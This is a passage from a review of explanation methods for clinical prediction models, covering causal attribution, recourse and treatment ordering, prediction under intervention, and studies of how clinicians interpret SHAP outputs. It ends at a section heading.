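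Causal Shapley values correct the impression that smoking is unimportant, but they do not help with insulin, because they still explain the model's prediction, which depends on the insulin entry. The average prediction is 16% and the patient's is 40%, so insulin gets all 24 percentage points under both standard and causal Shapley values. Specifying the correct causal relationships between the features does not fix a model that uses one of them as a stand-in for an unrecorded disease.

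Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, therefore attribute a change in the real outcome instead of the prediction. CAS stands for Causal Attribution Score. An analyst first lists some actions, each with a current level and a target level. The quantity to divide is the expected outcome under each combination of actions:

$$v_x(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y(a(S))\mid X=x\bigr]$$

The Shapley formula turns this into a contribution $\phi_j$ for each action, and the score is that action's share of the total:

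$$\text{CAS}_j=\frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k|\phi_k|}$$

Suppose good causal evidence shows that the invented patient's real risk is 25% now, 20% after stopping smoking, 18% after treating blood pressure and 12% after both. The contributions are −5.5 points for smoking and −7.5 for blood pressure, and the scores are 0.42 and 0.58. The scores would be the same if the reductions were a tenth as large, so they don't show whether the effort is worthwhile. Georgiades and Varnava say that anyone choosing an action must keep the original contributions and their signs. Like SHAP values, the contributions don't show which change to make first.

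Georgiades and Varnava tested the score in eight simulations of 2,200 cases each, with three possible actions whose effects were known. Its average error was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for a method that measured each action alone and 0.213 for one that used population averages. Its advantage over measuring each action alone disappeared when the actions did not interact. The score found the most important action only slightly more often, in 80.3% of cases rather than 77.5%.

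They also applied a related score to real data on pensions and unemployment, to find which background characteristics explain why a treatment's effect differs between people. In the unemployment data, having exactly one dependant ranked 13th in SHAP's explanation of the predicted outcome and 2nd in the explanation of differences in the effect. The two rankings measure different things, and neither implies that changing the characteristic would help. The approach has not yet been tested on medical data.

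CAS needs a trustworthy estimate of how each combination of actions would affect the outcome (a prediction under intervention), not a causal graph of every feature.

### When nobody knows the causal graph

The main objection to all these methods is that they require causal knowledge that medicine seldom has. Carriero and colleagues note that causal graphs are rarely available for clinical prediction models with many features. König and colleagues concede this and add that it is hard to test whether hidden confounders exist. They reply that no method can guide action without causal knowledge. That is right, and it justifies the aim of these methods, but it does not make the causal graphs they need any more available.

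The method of Heskes and colleagues requires only a partial causal order, for example that age and sex come before smoking, and smoking before blood pressure. For features at the same level, someone must still decide whether they influence each other or share a hidden cause, because the same data can fit both accounts. Their example is obesity and sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Suppose a model predicts hours of sleep from apnoea alone. Obesity should get part of the credit for the prediction if obesity and apnoea affect each other, but none if a genetic predisposition causes both.

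*Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the causal graph from data using the PC algorithm. The algorithm tests which features remain associated after adjusting for others, then draws an arrow where the pattern of associations allows only one direction. Some connections usually remain without a direction, so the next step can give several possible estimates of the same feature's effect.

In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) look for actions that work under every causal graph that fits the data. In their opening example, the data cannot show whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce their debt or their debt prevents them from saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both and takes slightly more effort.

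An action that works under every graph may not exist, so the researchers also tried accepting actions that work under most of them. In one simulation, 20 graphs fitted the data equally well, and 1,000 people needed advice.

| Graphs under which the advice had to work | People who got advice | People for whom it worked |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 341 | 251 |
| At least 16 | 436 | 184 |

The looser rule gave advice to more people and helped fewer of them, because the true graph could be one of the four it ignored. All 436 recommendations passed a fresh check against the fitted models, yet fewer than half worked. The stricter rule seems better for patients, because advice that fails wastes their effort and may make them trust later advice less.

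The strict rule is harder to satisfy when there are limits on what people can change. In a partly simulated loan dataset with four possible graphs, there was advice that met the rule for 94% of applicants when they could change their savings directly, and for 20% when they could not. With eight possible graphs, the 20% fell to 2%.

Another uncertainty is that a person's unrecorded circumstances may change between one prediction and the next. A student who resits a failed exam two weeks later has the same ability but perhaps less stress and more sleep. Earlier causal methods hold all such circumstances fixed, as in the calculation of the applicant's savings. Plečko and colleagues allow some of them to change, and show how to estimate the results from records of the same people before and after they act. Hospitals that see patients repeatedly may be able to collect such records.

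Li and colleagues count advice as successful when it changes the model's decision, so their figures don't measure whether a patient's health improves. They also assume that there are no hidden confounders. Diabetes was a hidden confounder in the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, and agreement among graphs that left it out, however many, would not have made it safe to stop insulin.

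## What is needed to put steps in order and estimate their effect?

A patient who knows that smoking and high blood pressure cause the disease still has to decide what to do first and how to do it. The table lists what a plan requires, using blood pressure as an example.

| A plan needs | Example |
|---|---|
| An action that changes the feature | A named drug and dose, or less salt |
| The size of its effect on the outcome | How much less likely a heart attack becomes |
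| The timing of that effect | How long the drug takes to work |
| Its burden and side effects | Daily tablets, dizziness, extra visits |
| Its dependence on other steps | Weight loss may leave less pressure for the drug to lower |
| The patient's preferences | Whether they would rather take tablets or change their diet |

A prediction model does not contain the information needed to order steps and estimate their effect, so no explanation of the model can supply it. Computer scientists have tried to provide part of it by ordering the steps in counterfactual explanations. Medical statisticians have built models that estimate a patient's risk under a stated treatment.

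### Ordering changes by their knock-on effects

Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, search for a set of changes $a$ and an order $\sigma$ at the same time:

$$\min_{a,\sigma}\; C_{\text{dist}}(a\mid x)+\gamma\, C_{\text{ord}}(a,\sigma\mid M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=\text{target}$$

$C_{\text{dist}}$ is the cost of the changes, as in other recourse methods. $C_{\text{ord}}$ is the cost of making them in a particular order, and $\gamma$ sets how much the order counts. $M$ is a table of knock-on effects, in which $M_{ij}$ is the change in feature $j$ when feature $i$ rises by one unit. The cost of step $k$ depends on how much of the change the earlier steps have already produced:

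$$\Delta_k=a_{\sigma_k}-\sum_{l<k}M_{\sigma_l,\sigma_k}\,\Delta_l,\qquad C_{\text{ord}}=\sum_k s_{\sigma_k}|\Delta_k|$$

The factors $s$ put the features on a common scale.

Suppose a patient needs to lower their body mass index (BMI) by 5 and their systolic blood pressure by 10, and each unit of BMI lost lowers the pressure by 0.7. If they lose weight first, their pressure falls by 3.5, which leaves 6.5 for the second step. Counting every unit equally, the changes add up to 5 + 6.5 = 11.5. If they treat the pressure first, the total is 10 + 5 = 15. The method chooses the order with the smaller total, so it puts weight loss first.

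The formula assumes that later steps don't change the results of earlier ones, which can distort the order. In one of Kanamori and colleagues' examples, a loan applicant has to raise a health score by 3 points and work more, which lowers the health score by 0.5. The method recommends improving health first because it then counts a health increase of 3 points instead of 3.5. That order seems easier only because the formula leaves out the half point the applicant would lose by working more afterwards.

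Kanamori and colleagues also tested the method on a diabetes dataset with eight features. For one person, it recommended lowering insulin by 32, then glucose by 8.5, skin thickness by 2.5 and finally BMI by 0.8. A simpler method, which picks the easiest remaining change at each step, recommended the same changes in reverse order. Its ordering cost was 0.825, compared with 0.528 for the new method. The comparison favours the new method because it uses the cost that the method minimises.

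These steps are measurements, not actions, like the insulin targets that Wachter and colleagues' search produced. Their order came from a causal graph that a program estimated from the data. A clinician would be more likely to start with weight and expect insulin and glucose to follow. Kanamori and colleagues left tests with users for later work.

*Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* (2021) likewise lets earlier actions change the effort required for later ones and their effect, but it offers several sequences for people to choose from.

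### Sequential recourse

Sequential recourse divides a large change into a series of smaller ones. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) treats this as finding the cheapest path from the person's record $x_0$ to a record $x_T$ with the desired prediction:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(x_t-x_{t+1})^{\top}A\,(x_t-x_{t+1})$$

The matrix $A$ holds the weights of the different changes, and the program learns these weights from the person's preferences. The penalty grows with the square of each change, so two half-steps together carry half the penalty of one full step, and the method therefore favours gradual paths.

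*Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) applies a related method to a model that predicts whether a patient is ready to leave intensive care. The method looks for a path through values common among recorded patients, assuming that common values are easier to reach. It found a path for all 2,806 test patients. For one patient with a fever, the path involved lowering the temperature and blood bicarbonate and taking the patient off the ventilator, which the researchers consider clinically meaningful.

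In another path, a patient with breathing problems went back on the ventilator partway through, and the time they had already spent in intensive care became shorter. Small and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can act on the shorter stay, but suggest that it could prompt a clinician to reconsider the decision. Such a path links similar records and does not follow patients over time, so it doesn't show that anyone recovered in that order. The researchers had not yet assessed whether intensive care clinicians find the paths useful.

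The steps in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) are treatments, which makes them closer to a plan. The researchers took one course of sepsis that had ended badly and sampled 200 alternative courses with different antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. The more treatment decisions they allowed to change, the more often the patient's vital signs returned to normal. Sampling these courses required a model of how vital signs respond to each treatment, which an ordinary prediction model does not provide.

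### How long each step takes

Kanamori and colleagues' method treats the order of steps as irrelevant when no feature affects another. If stopping smoking does not change the hypothetical patient's blood pressure, the method scores both orders the same, even though one can leave the patient at high risk for much longer.

Suppose the invented model's effects are causal, the patient takes one step at a time, and each step lowers the risk only once it is complete. Treating blood pressure takes 1 month and stopping smoking takes 6. Both orders end at a risk of 12%. We can compare them by counting point-months, where one point-month is one percentage point of risk above 12% for one month.

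| Order | During the first step | During the second step | Total point-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | 1 month at 25%: 13 | 6 months at 16%: 24 | 37 |
| Smoking first | 6 months at 25%: 78 | 1 month at 15%: 3 | 81 |

Treating blood pressure should come first because it lowers the risk by 9 points per month of effort, compared with about 1.7 for stopping smoking. This holds even though stopping smoking lowers the risk more in total, by 10 points rather than 9. Blood pressure would stay first unless treating it took more than 5.4 months. SHAP and LIME charts don't show how long each step takes.

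Point-months are a rough measure, since a ten-year risk isn't spread evenly over the months, and they leave out side effects and effort. A patient who can manage both steps at once would do better, with 33 point-months. Guidelines may also set an order for other reasons. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* describes UK guidelines that recommend considering statins, which lower cholesterol, for people with a ten-year cardiovascular risk above 10%, but say clinicians should first encourage changes such as stopping smoking and losing weight.

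Researchers have only recently built time into recourse. *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) counts the time an action needs to take effect as part of that action's cost, and reports finding no leading method that had considered how features and actions relate in time. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) points out that advice can become invalid before a person finishes following it. A loan applicant told to get a degree may graduate after the requirements have changed, and any new advice will also take time to follow. Patients face a similar problem because they age while carrying out a plan.

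### Estimating risk under a stated treatment

The ordering example assumed that the model's drops in risk were real. Prediction under intervention replaces that assumption with an estimate of what would happen to similar patients if they all received a stated treatment. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, define the quantity as

$$R^{a}(\tau\mid X)=\Pr\bigl(T^{a}<\tau\mid X\bigr)$$

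$X$ is what we know about the patient now, and $a$ is a treatment strategy, such as "start now and continue" or "never start". $T^{a}$ is the time at which the disease or death would occur under that strategy, and $\tau$ is the period of interest, such as ten years. An ordinary prediction model instead estimates the risk under the mix of treatments that past patients received.

*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) shows how an accurate prediction can lead to a harmful treatment decision. A model correctly predicts that people with advanced lung cancer die sooner if their tumours grow fast. A clinician might therefore withhold radiotherapy from these patients, expecting them to die before they could benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it helps most. Withholding it would worsen their survival, and the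 model would still look accurate because it had predicted early deaths.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Randomised trials get around this by assigning treatment by chance, which makes the groups comparable. However, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, note that trials are often small and have strict entry criteria. Researchers who use ordinary medical records instead have to make three assumptions:

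- **Exchangeability:** among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who got the treatment and those who did not would have had the same outcomes under the same treatment. Unmeasured confounding breaks this assumption.
- **Consistency:** the outcome of a patient who followed the strategy is the outcome that the strategy would produce.
- **Positivity:** every type of patient had some chance of getting each treatment.

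Keogh and van Geloven applied the approach to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. The estimated three-year risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, averaged 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The model was fairly good at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant, with a c-index of 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was much worse at ranking them by their risk with a transplant, with a c-index of 0.56.

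They also had to check predictions for situations that many patients never experienced. To test the "no transplant" predictions, they stopped following each patient at transplant and gave more weight to similar patients who were still waiting. They cite a review of 13 studies of prediction under intervention, which found that none had assessed how well its predictions performed.

### Combining a baseline risk with a treatment effect

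A simpler method takes the patient's risk from an existing model and multiplies it by a relative risk from trials or other causal studies:

$$\text{risk with the intervention}=\text{baseline risk}\times\text{relative risk}$$

*Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from New Zealand. The median smoker had a five-year cardiovascular risk of 3.89%. The relative risk after stopping smoking is 0.73 in published research, so the risk falls to 2.84%.

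One study used data from 453,451 patients to compare three ways of obtaining the relative risk for a change: altering a patient's input to the prediction model, estimating the effect from the patients' records with adjustment for confounders, and taking it from published reviews. A relative risk below 1 means the change lowers the risk.

| Change | Changing the entry | Adjusted records | Published reviews |
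|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lower blood pressure without drugs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Start blood pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Lower cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Start cholesterol drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

Changing the entry gave a result close to the published figure in four of the five rows. In the other row, it made blood pressure drugs look harmful, even though the researchers had also lowered the blood pressure entry to 130. A user who had only the model could not tell which row was wrong. Adjusting the records for confounders did not solve the problem, and Lin and colleagues say the apparent harm was almost certainly due to remaining confounding. The adjusted estimates were also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 1.20 for stopping smoking.

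For the invented patient, the published relative risk is 0.73 for both treating blood pressure and stopping smoking. If the effects multiply, the patient's risk would be about 18% after either change and 13% after both. The model gave 15% and 16% for the single changes and 12% for both. With the published effects, treating blood pressure first leaves 41 point-months and stopping smoking first leaves 75, so the order stays the same, although the benefits are smaller.

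The multiplication also assumes that the baseline is the risk without the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that QRISK3, a model UK clinicians use when deciding about statins, did not account for statins that people started after joining the study. A patient's predicted risk may therefore be low because similar people later took statins, in which case it understates the risk without them.

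### Calculators that include treatment effects

The Million Hearts tool, a US calculator for preventing heart attacks and strokes, uses this kind of multiplication. It uses a standard equation to calculate the patient's risk at the first visit, then adjusts that risk as the patient starts treatments or changes risk factors. Lin and colleagues took their published relative risks from this tool, whose developers drew on an overview of 35 systematic reviews. PREDICT, a breast cancer calculator unrelated to the New Zealand heart model, fixes its treatment effects at values from published trials. Clinicians use it just after surgery, when they and the patient are considering further treatment, so its predictions have a clear starting point.

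In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed a more detailed method using the records of 4 million people in the UK. An ordinary prediction model gives the risk at the first visit, and a separate causal component accounts for every later change. They illustrate the method with Jane, a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, a systolic pressure of 140, a BMI of 30 and raised cholesterol.

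| Option | Jane's ten-year cardiovascular risk (%) |
|---|---|
| No change | 16.9 |
| Blood pressure drugs, pressure falls to 130 | 13.5 |
| Blood pressure drugs, pressure falls to 120 | 10.7 |
| Statins | 12.6 |
| Diet, BMI falls to 25 | 15.2 |
| All risk factors at healthy levels | 6.2 |

The effect estimates come from published reviews. Each extra unit of systolic pressure multiplies the hazard, the rate at which disease occurs, by 1.025. Lowering the pressure by 20 therefore divides the hazard by $1.025^{20}$, or about 1.64, which lowers the risk from 16.9% to about 10.7%. The diet figure includes indirect effects, because losing 5 units of BMI also lowers Jane's systolic pressure by 3.5 and her cholesterol by about 0.5.

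This table comes much closer to what a patient needs than an attribution chart. It also shows why the action matters as well as the feature. Blood pressure drugs help Jane more than statins if they lower her pressure to 120, but less if they lower it only to 130.

When a plan has several steps, a model can count the same benefit twice. In a simpler model that Sperrin and colleagues tested, Jane's risk on blood pressure drugs was 12.8%. When she returned three months later with a pressure of 120, the same model gave 11.1%, because it counted the benefit once for taking the drug and again for the lower pressure. The newer method avoids this by keeping her original measurements in the baseline and applying the causal effects only to what has changed since.

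It can then update the plan. If Jane returns with a BMI of 25 and cholesterol lower by 1, her risk is 12.8%, and lowering her blood pressure to 120 would reduce it to 8.1%, a drop of 4.7 percentage points. Treating her blood pressure at the start would have reduced her risk by 6.1 points. In *Risk-based decision making* (2023), Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues had earlier set out what such repeated predictions should estimate.

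### Why a patient's result may differ

Trials measure average effects. Applying one relative risk to everybody produces larger estimated benefits, in percentage points, for people at higher risk, but assumes that the relative effect is the same for everyone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues explain that testing this assumption by comparing subgroups would take more trial patients than anyone could recruit. Statistical models can estimate how effects vary, but in simulations in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026), predictions from logistic regression were less accurate for people at high or low baseline risk than for those in the middle.

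Evidence on combinations is weaker still. Jane's 6.2% was calculated from separate effects, and no trial tested that combination on people like her. Sperrin and colleagues assume that the effects combine without interactions on the model's scale, and that a given fall in blood pressure has the same benefit through that pathway whether it comes from drugs or diet. They also say reliable estimates for lifestyle changes are generally unavailable. Their main checks assume that the imported effects are correct. An alternative check suggested that the predictions were inaccurate, but too few patients had followed the required treatment patterns for this check to be reliable.

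Many patients don't complete their plans. In the New Zealand data, 2,019 of the 18,258 smokers who had a follow-up visit within two years had stopped (11%). That figure includes people who hadn't tried to stop, so it isn't the success rate of an attempt. But if the invented patient had the same chance, advice to stop smoking would lower their expected risk by 1.1 points, from 25% to 23.9%. A plan that delayed blood pressure treatment until the patient had stopped smoking could leave most people at 25%.

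Some recourse methods now allow for incomplete steps. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) notes that errors build up over a sequence, and generates plans that should still reach the target when people carry them out imperfectly. *SafeAR* (2023) considers the chance that a plan leaves someone in a worse position that is hard to recover from, and lets people choose a plan based on how much risk they will accept. Another approach, which *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) calls "iterative partial fulfilment", gives new advice after each partial success.

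Even a well-calculated recommendation can fail because of its wording. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), experts compared generic health plans with plans based on counterfactuals from wearable devices. Several preferred the counterfactual plans because they offered more than one route. But one expert warned that a user told to add 1,000 steps per day might think they had to walk 1,000 more steps each day than the day before.

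## How do clinicians read attribution outputs?

In a hospital, a clinician usually sees the attribution chart first and decides what, if anything, to tell the patient about it. Researchers have tested whether clinicians can read these charts, whether they like them, and whether seeing the charts makes clinicians more willing to follow a system's advice. Much less is known about what clinicians conclude about treatment from a chart.

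### A near-perfect score on a sepsis tool

The best result for SHAP comes from *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026). The tool is the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates the risk that a patient with a suspected infection has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Fifteen nurses and 15 "providers" (an American term for doctors and others who direct treatment) each made eight assessments of real cases. They interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). In every assessment they reported that the values helped them understand how the algorithm had reached its result, and all 30 preferred the screen that included the SHAP values.

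The 98% figure is more impressive if the questions were hard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the tool in 2024. Its summary of the device, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, describes what users see. A model made of 1,000 decision trees uses up to 22 measurements to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Below the score, the screen lists measurements under two headings, one for parameters that increase the risk of sepsis and one for those that decrease it. A sample screen for a patient with a score of 92 includes these entries.

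| Increasing the risk | Decreasing the risk |
|---|---|
| Respiratory rate, 63 breaths a minute | Platelets, 423 |
| Systolic blood pressure, 77 | Creatinine, 0.85 |
| Temperature, 39.9 °C | Age, 56 |
| Sodium, 150 | White blood cells, 11.5 |

The study's two primary outcomes were correct interpretation and self-reported understanding, and neither measured what the clinicians would do for the patient. If a correct interpretation meant saying whether a measurement had raised or lowered the score, a clinician could give it just by reading the heading. The result still matters, because a chart that clinicians misread at this level would be useless.

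Even in this example, reading the screen correctly does not tell a clinician what to do. A clinician can see that a sodium level of 150 raised the score, but lowering the sodium would not treat an infection. Very low blood pressure does need urgent treatment in sepsis, but clinicians know this from their training and could not learn it from the screen. The FDA summary also excludes using the score to check whether a treatment is working.

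The white blood cell count is easy to misunderstand in another way. It often rises during an infection, and 11.5 is slightly above the usual range, yet it appears among the parameters that decrease the risk. This is probably because the baseline is the average for the patients in the training data. All of them had a blood culture because a clinician suspected infection, and many probably had higher counts. Age 56 probably appears in the same column because the average training patient was 64. A clinician could correctly read that the count lowered the score but wrongly conclude that it was a sign of health.

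The researchers also had an interest in the result. At least four of them, including Watson, work for Prenosis, the company that makes the tool, according to the affiliations in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026). That paper describes the clinical interpretability of the SHAP values as "separately validated", but some of the same people did the validation. Their interest doesn't make the count of 235 wrong, but it is a reason for outsiders to repeat the test with harder questions, especially as the FDA lists over-reliance on this type of device and misinterpretation of its results among the risks to health.

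### Explanations make clinicians follow advice more closely

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) looked at decisions instead of comprehension. Its 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about short case descriptions before and after seeing a system's advice, with six cases in each of three conditions:

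- the system's result alone
- the result with SHAP values
- the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation

The researchers varied the order of the conditions between participants, so that practice or tiredness would not favour one of them. They measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first judgement towards the system's advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final judgement}-\text{first judgement}}{\text{advice}-\text{first judgement}}$$

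Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood and the system recommends 4. If the surgeon then orders 3, the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if the surgeon stayed at 2, and 1 if the surgeon ordered 4.

| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, all participants (about) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Senior doctors | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
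| Fellows (doctors in specialist training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (junior doctors) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Usability, 0 to 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

SHAP accounts for about half of the total rise in acceptance, and the clinical interpretation accounts for the other half. Senior doctors were the most sceptical when they saw only the result, but with the full explanation they followed the advice as closely as the residents did. Acceptance changed little among doctors in surgical departments, and the differences between conditions for both these doctors and the fellows could easily be due to chance. These subgroups are small, so the contrast between emergency and surgical departments needs further research before it supports any conclusion about surgeons.

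On the usability questions, which used a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I think I would like to use this system frequently" rose from 2.97 to 3.63 with SHAP and to 4.08 with the clinical interpretation. Confidence in using the system rose less, from 2.75 to 3.30 with SHAP and to 3.49 with the clinical interpretation. Ratings of unnecessary complexity stayed just below 2 throughout, so the extra material did not make the system seem more complicated.

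None of this shows that the doctors made better decisions. If the patient in the example needed 2 units, the surgeon's first judgement was right, and a weight of advice of 0.5 means that the surgeon moved halfway towards the system's wrong recommendation. With a bad system, a score of 1 would be harmful because doctors would fully adopt its wrong recommendations. To find out whether explanations make diagnoses and treatment choices more accurate, experiments need to compare doctors' decisions with a correct answer.

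The design also doesn't show what the SHAP values contributed to the best condition, because no participant saw the clinical interpretation without them. The interpretation might have worked as well alone. It may also have persuaded doctors by giving medical reasons that SHAP values do not contain. A bar for a low platelet count, which is all the SHAP calculation supports, is less convincing than a sentence that explains why the patient is likely to bleed.

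### Agreement with wrong predictions

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, show more clearly how acceptance can go wrong, because they knew which predictions were correct. They asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to judge predictions of whether Covid-19 patients needed admission or could go home. Five specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine, and all watched a training video on how to read the explanations.

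Each clinician saw ten real cases, each with three explanations side by side. The first was a SHAP chart. The second came from AraucanaXAI, which builds a small decision tree from cases similar to the patient's, so a reader can follow the tree as a series of if-then rules. The third was a Bayesian network, a model that links the features and the outcome through probabilities and can be inspected directly.

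Each clinician reviewed ten predictions, five of which were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong, but not how many or which. On average, they agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions out of the total of 100, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of automation bias here, the tendency to go along with a machine.

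The study counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors decided during the pandemic, and those decisions may not all have been right. The researchers showed the correct predictions first to avoid putting clinicians off the explanations, which may have built trust before the errors began. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that SHAP or the other methods caused the agreement. It does show that three explanations and some training were not enough to make clinicians reject most of the wrong predictions.

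After each case, the clinicians rated two statements about each explanation from 1 to 6. One was that it was intuitively understandable, and the other was "The explanation helps me take a proper decision about the case at hand", which the researchers call actionability. SHAP was the favourite, mainly because it was simple.

The two ratings tended to rise together, with an overall correlation above 0.45, but the link was weak when emergency doctors or less experienced clinicians rated AraucanaXAI. A clinician who finds a chart easy to read tends to feel that it helps with the decision. But clinicians accepted so many wrong predictions that this feeling is a poor guide to whether the chart helped. The actionability rating also concerns the clinician's choice between admitting the patient and sending them home, not which of the patient's features to change.

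Clinicians' ratings also differed a lot. The researchers paired each infectious disease specialist with an emergency doctor of similar experience and gave both the same ten cases. No pair reached even moderate agreement on any method. An average rating from ten people is therefore a poor predictor of how the next clinician will react.

### Why clinicians prefer the SHAP chart

Developers seldom ask clinicians about explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 heart studies, almost half of which did not evaluate their explanations. Only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals.

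Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals in Germany about a prototype that warns of imminent decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. In the planned system, a patch on the patient's skin will measure substances in the blood, and a model will update the risk as new readings arrive. For the interviews, the researchers used a single real case with seven clinical measurements and explained the same prediction with SHAP, with counterfactuals and with Anchors. An anchor is a short rule, such as "if these two values are high, the model almost always predicts a high risk".

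Most participants preferred SHAP because they found its graphics intuitive. They considered Anchors too superficial. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting actions, but Haas and colleagues warn that deriving treatment steps from counterfactuals requires careful limits and interpretation.

Haas and colleagues describe an earlier interview study with a similar result. The 11 clinicians in it liked SHAP for its ease and said that counterfactuals gave deeper insight but took more mental effort. Clinicians' preference for SHAP is therefore fairly consistent, though all the samples are small. They prefer it partly because they can take in the picture at a glance, and a designer could show other information just as clearly, such as the estimated risk under each treatment.

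### Features that only some specialists understand

The sepsis tool used features that clinicians already knew, which gave it an advantage. Prenosis chose measurements that doctors associate with sepsis or with patients getting worse, and most of them are routine vital signs and blood tests.

Clinicians had more difficulty with a tool being developed to detect cachexia early. Cachexia is a potentially fatal loss of muscle, and sometimes fat, that can accompany cancer. The tool analyses PET/CT scans, which combine images of the body's structure and metabolism. In interviews between 2022 and 2024, researchers showed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany a SHAP output for an imaginary patient and asked whether they could use it to spot anomalies or signs that the tool was malfunctioning.

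Only a minority of the clinicians, all experts in nuclear medicine, said they could use the listed features in a meaningful way. The oncologists, palliative care doctors and others who look after patients with cachexia mostly said they could not. These are self-reports, and nobody tested whether the nuclear medicine experts would have noticed a fault. To judge whether a feature should have a long bar, a reader has to know what the feature means, and the doctor who has to explain the result to the patient may not know.

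Most of the clinicians nevertheless wanted explanations. Seven called them essential, four called them "nice to have", and two gave answers that did not address the question. One who called them essential wanted to check the data behind an alert for errors, such as a wrongly entered weight, and an attribution can help with that. One who called them nice to have said that the choice of treatment would not depend on the reasons for the alert.

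Several clinicians misunderstood what an explanation of an AI system was. When the interviewers asked whether the tool should include an explanation, one clinician replied that it might be good to specify which part of the patient's nutrition to replace quickly. The interviewers corrected the misunderstanding and moved on, but the clinician had asked for a next step, which SHAP does not provide.

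### When two methods give different reasons

Different attribution methods can produce conflicting explanations of the same model's prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. A clinician who sees only one method's chart cannot tell from it whether another method would have ranked the features differently.

In the modified version of the invented model, high blood pressure matters mainly in people over 65. SHAP gave smoking 5 points and blood pressure 4. LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood would also give smoking 5, but blood pressure about 7. The two charts would rank smoking and blood pressure in opposite orders, even though neither contains an error.

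*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports how critical-care staff reacted to such conflicts. The participants were seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, most of whom worked with adults. Eleven had used decision support tools, none driven by AI, and the other three still worked with paper charts. In the interviews, they saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, whether a patient's vital signs will set off a hospital alarm. For each of two real patients, the screen showed the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods.

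For one patient, one method ranked the vital sign that later set off the alarm as the top factor, while the other method did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed it but ranked it differently. The alert was correct each time. The clinicians did not consider the conflicting factors a major concern as long as the alerts were accurate.

This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers deliberately chose correct alerts. On a ward, nobody knows for hours whether an alert is right, and conflicting reasons might be the only sign that it is wrong. Comparing explanations with the alarm is also a doubtful way to decide which is better. If the model predicted a fall in blood pressure from a rising heart rate, an explanation that listed heart rate would describe the model correctly but would not match the vital sign that set off the alarm.

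The clinicians' attitude makes sense for an alert, which mainly prompts them to examine the patient. Half of them said that explanations could ease mental overload and prompt safety checks, but the examination takes place whichever factors are listed. For a patient who wants to know what to change, however, the answer is different if one method ranks smoking first and another ranks blood pressure first.

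Rahman also found that clinicians wanted explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, and needed them less as they got to know a tool and learned how far to rely on it. A senior nurse thought that junior staff, who are still learning, needed explanations more than senior staff. But junior staff probably also have less experience to check an explanation against, so they may be less able to notice a bad one.

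### What clinicians add to the chart

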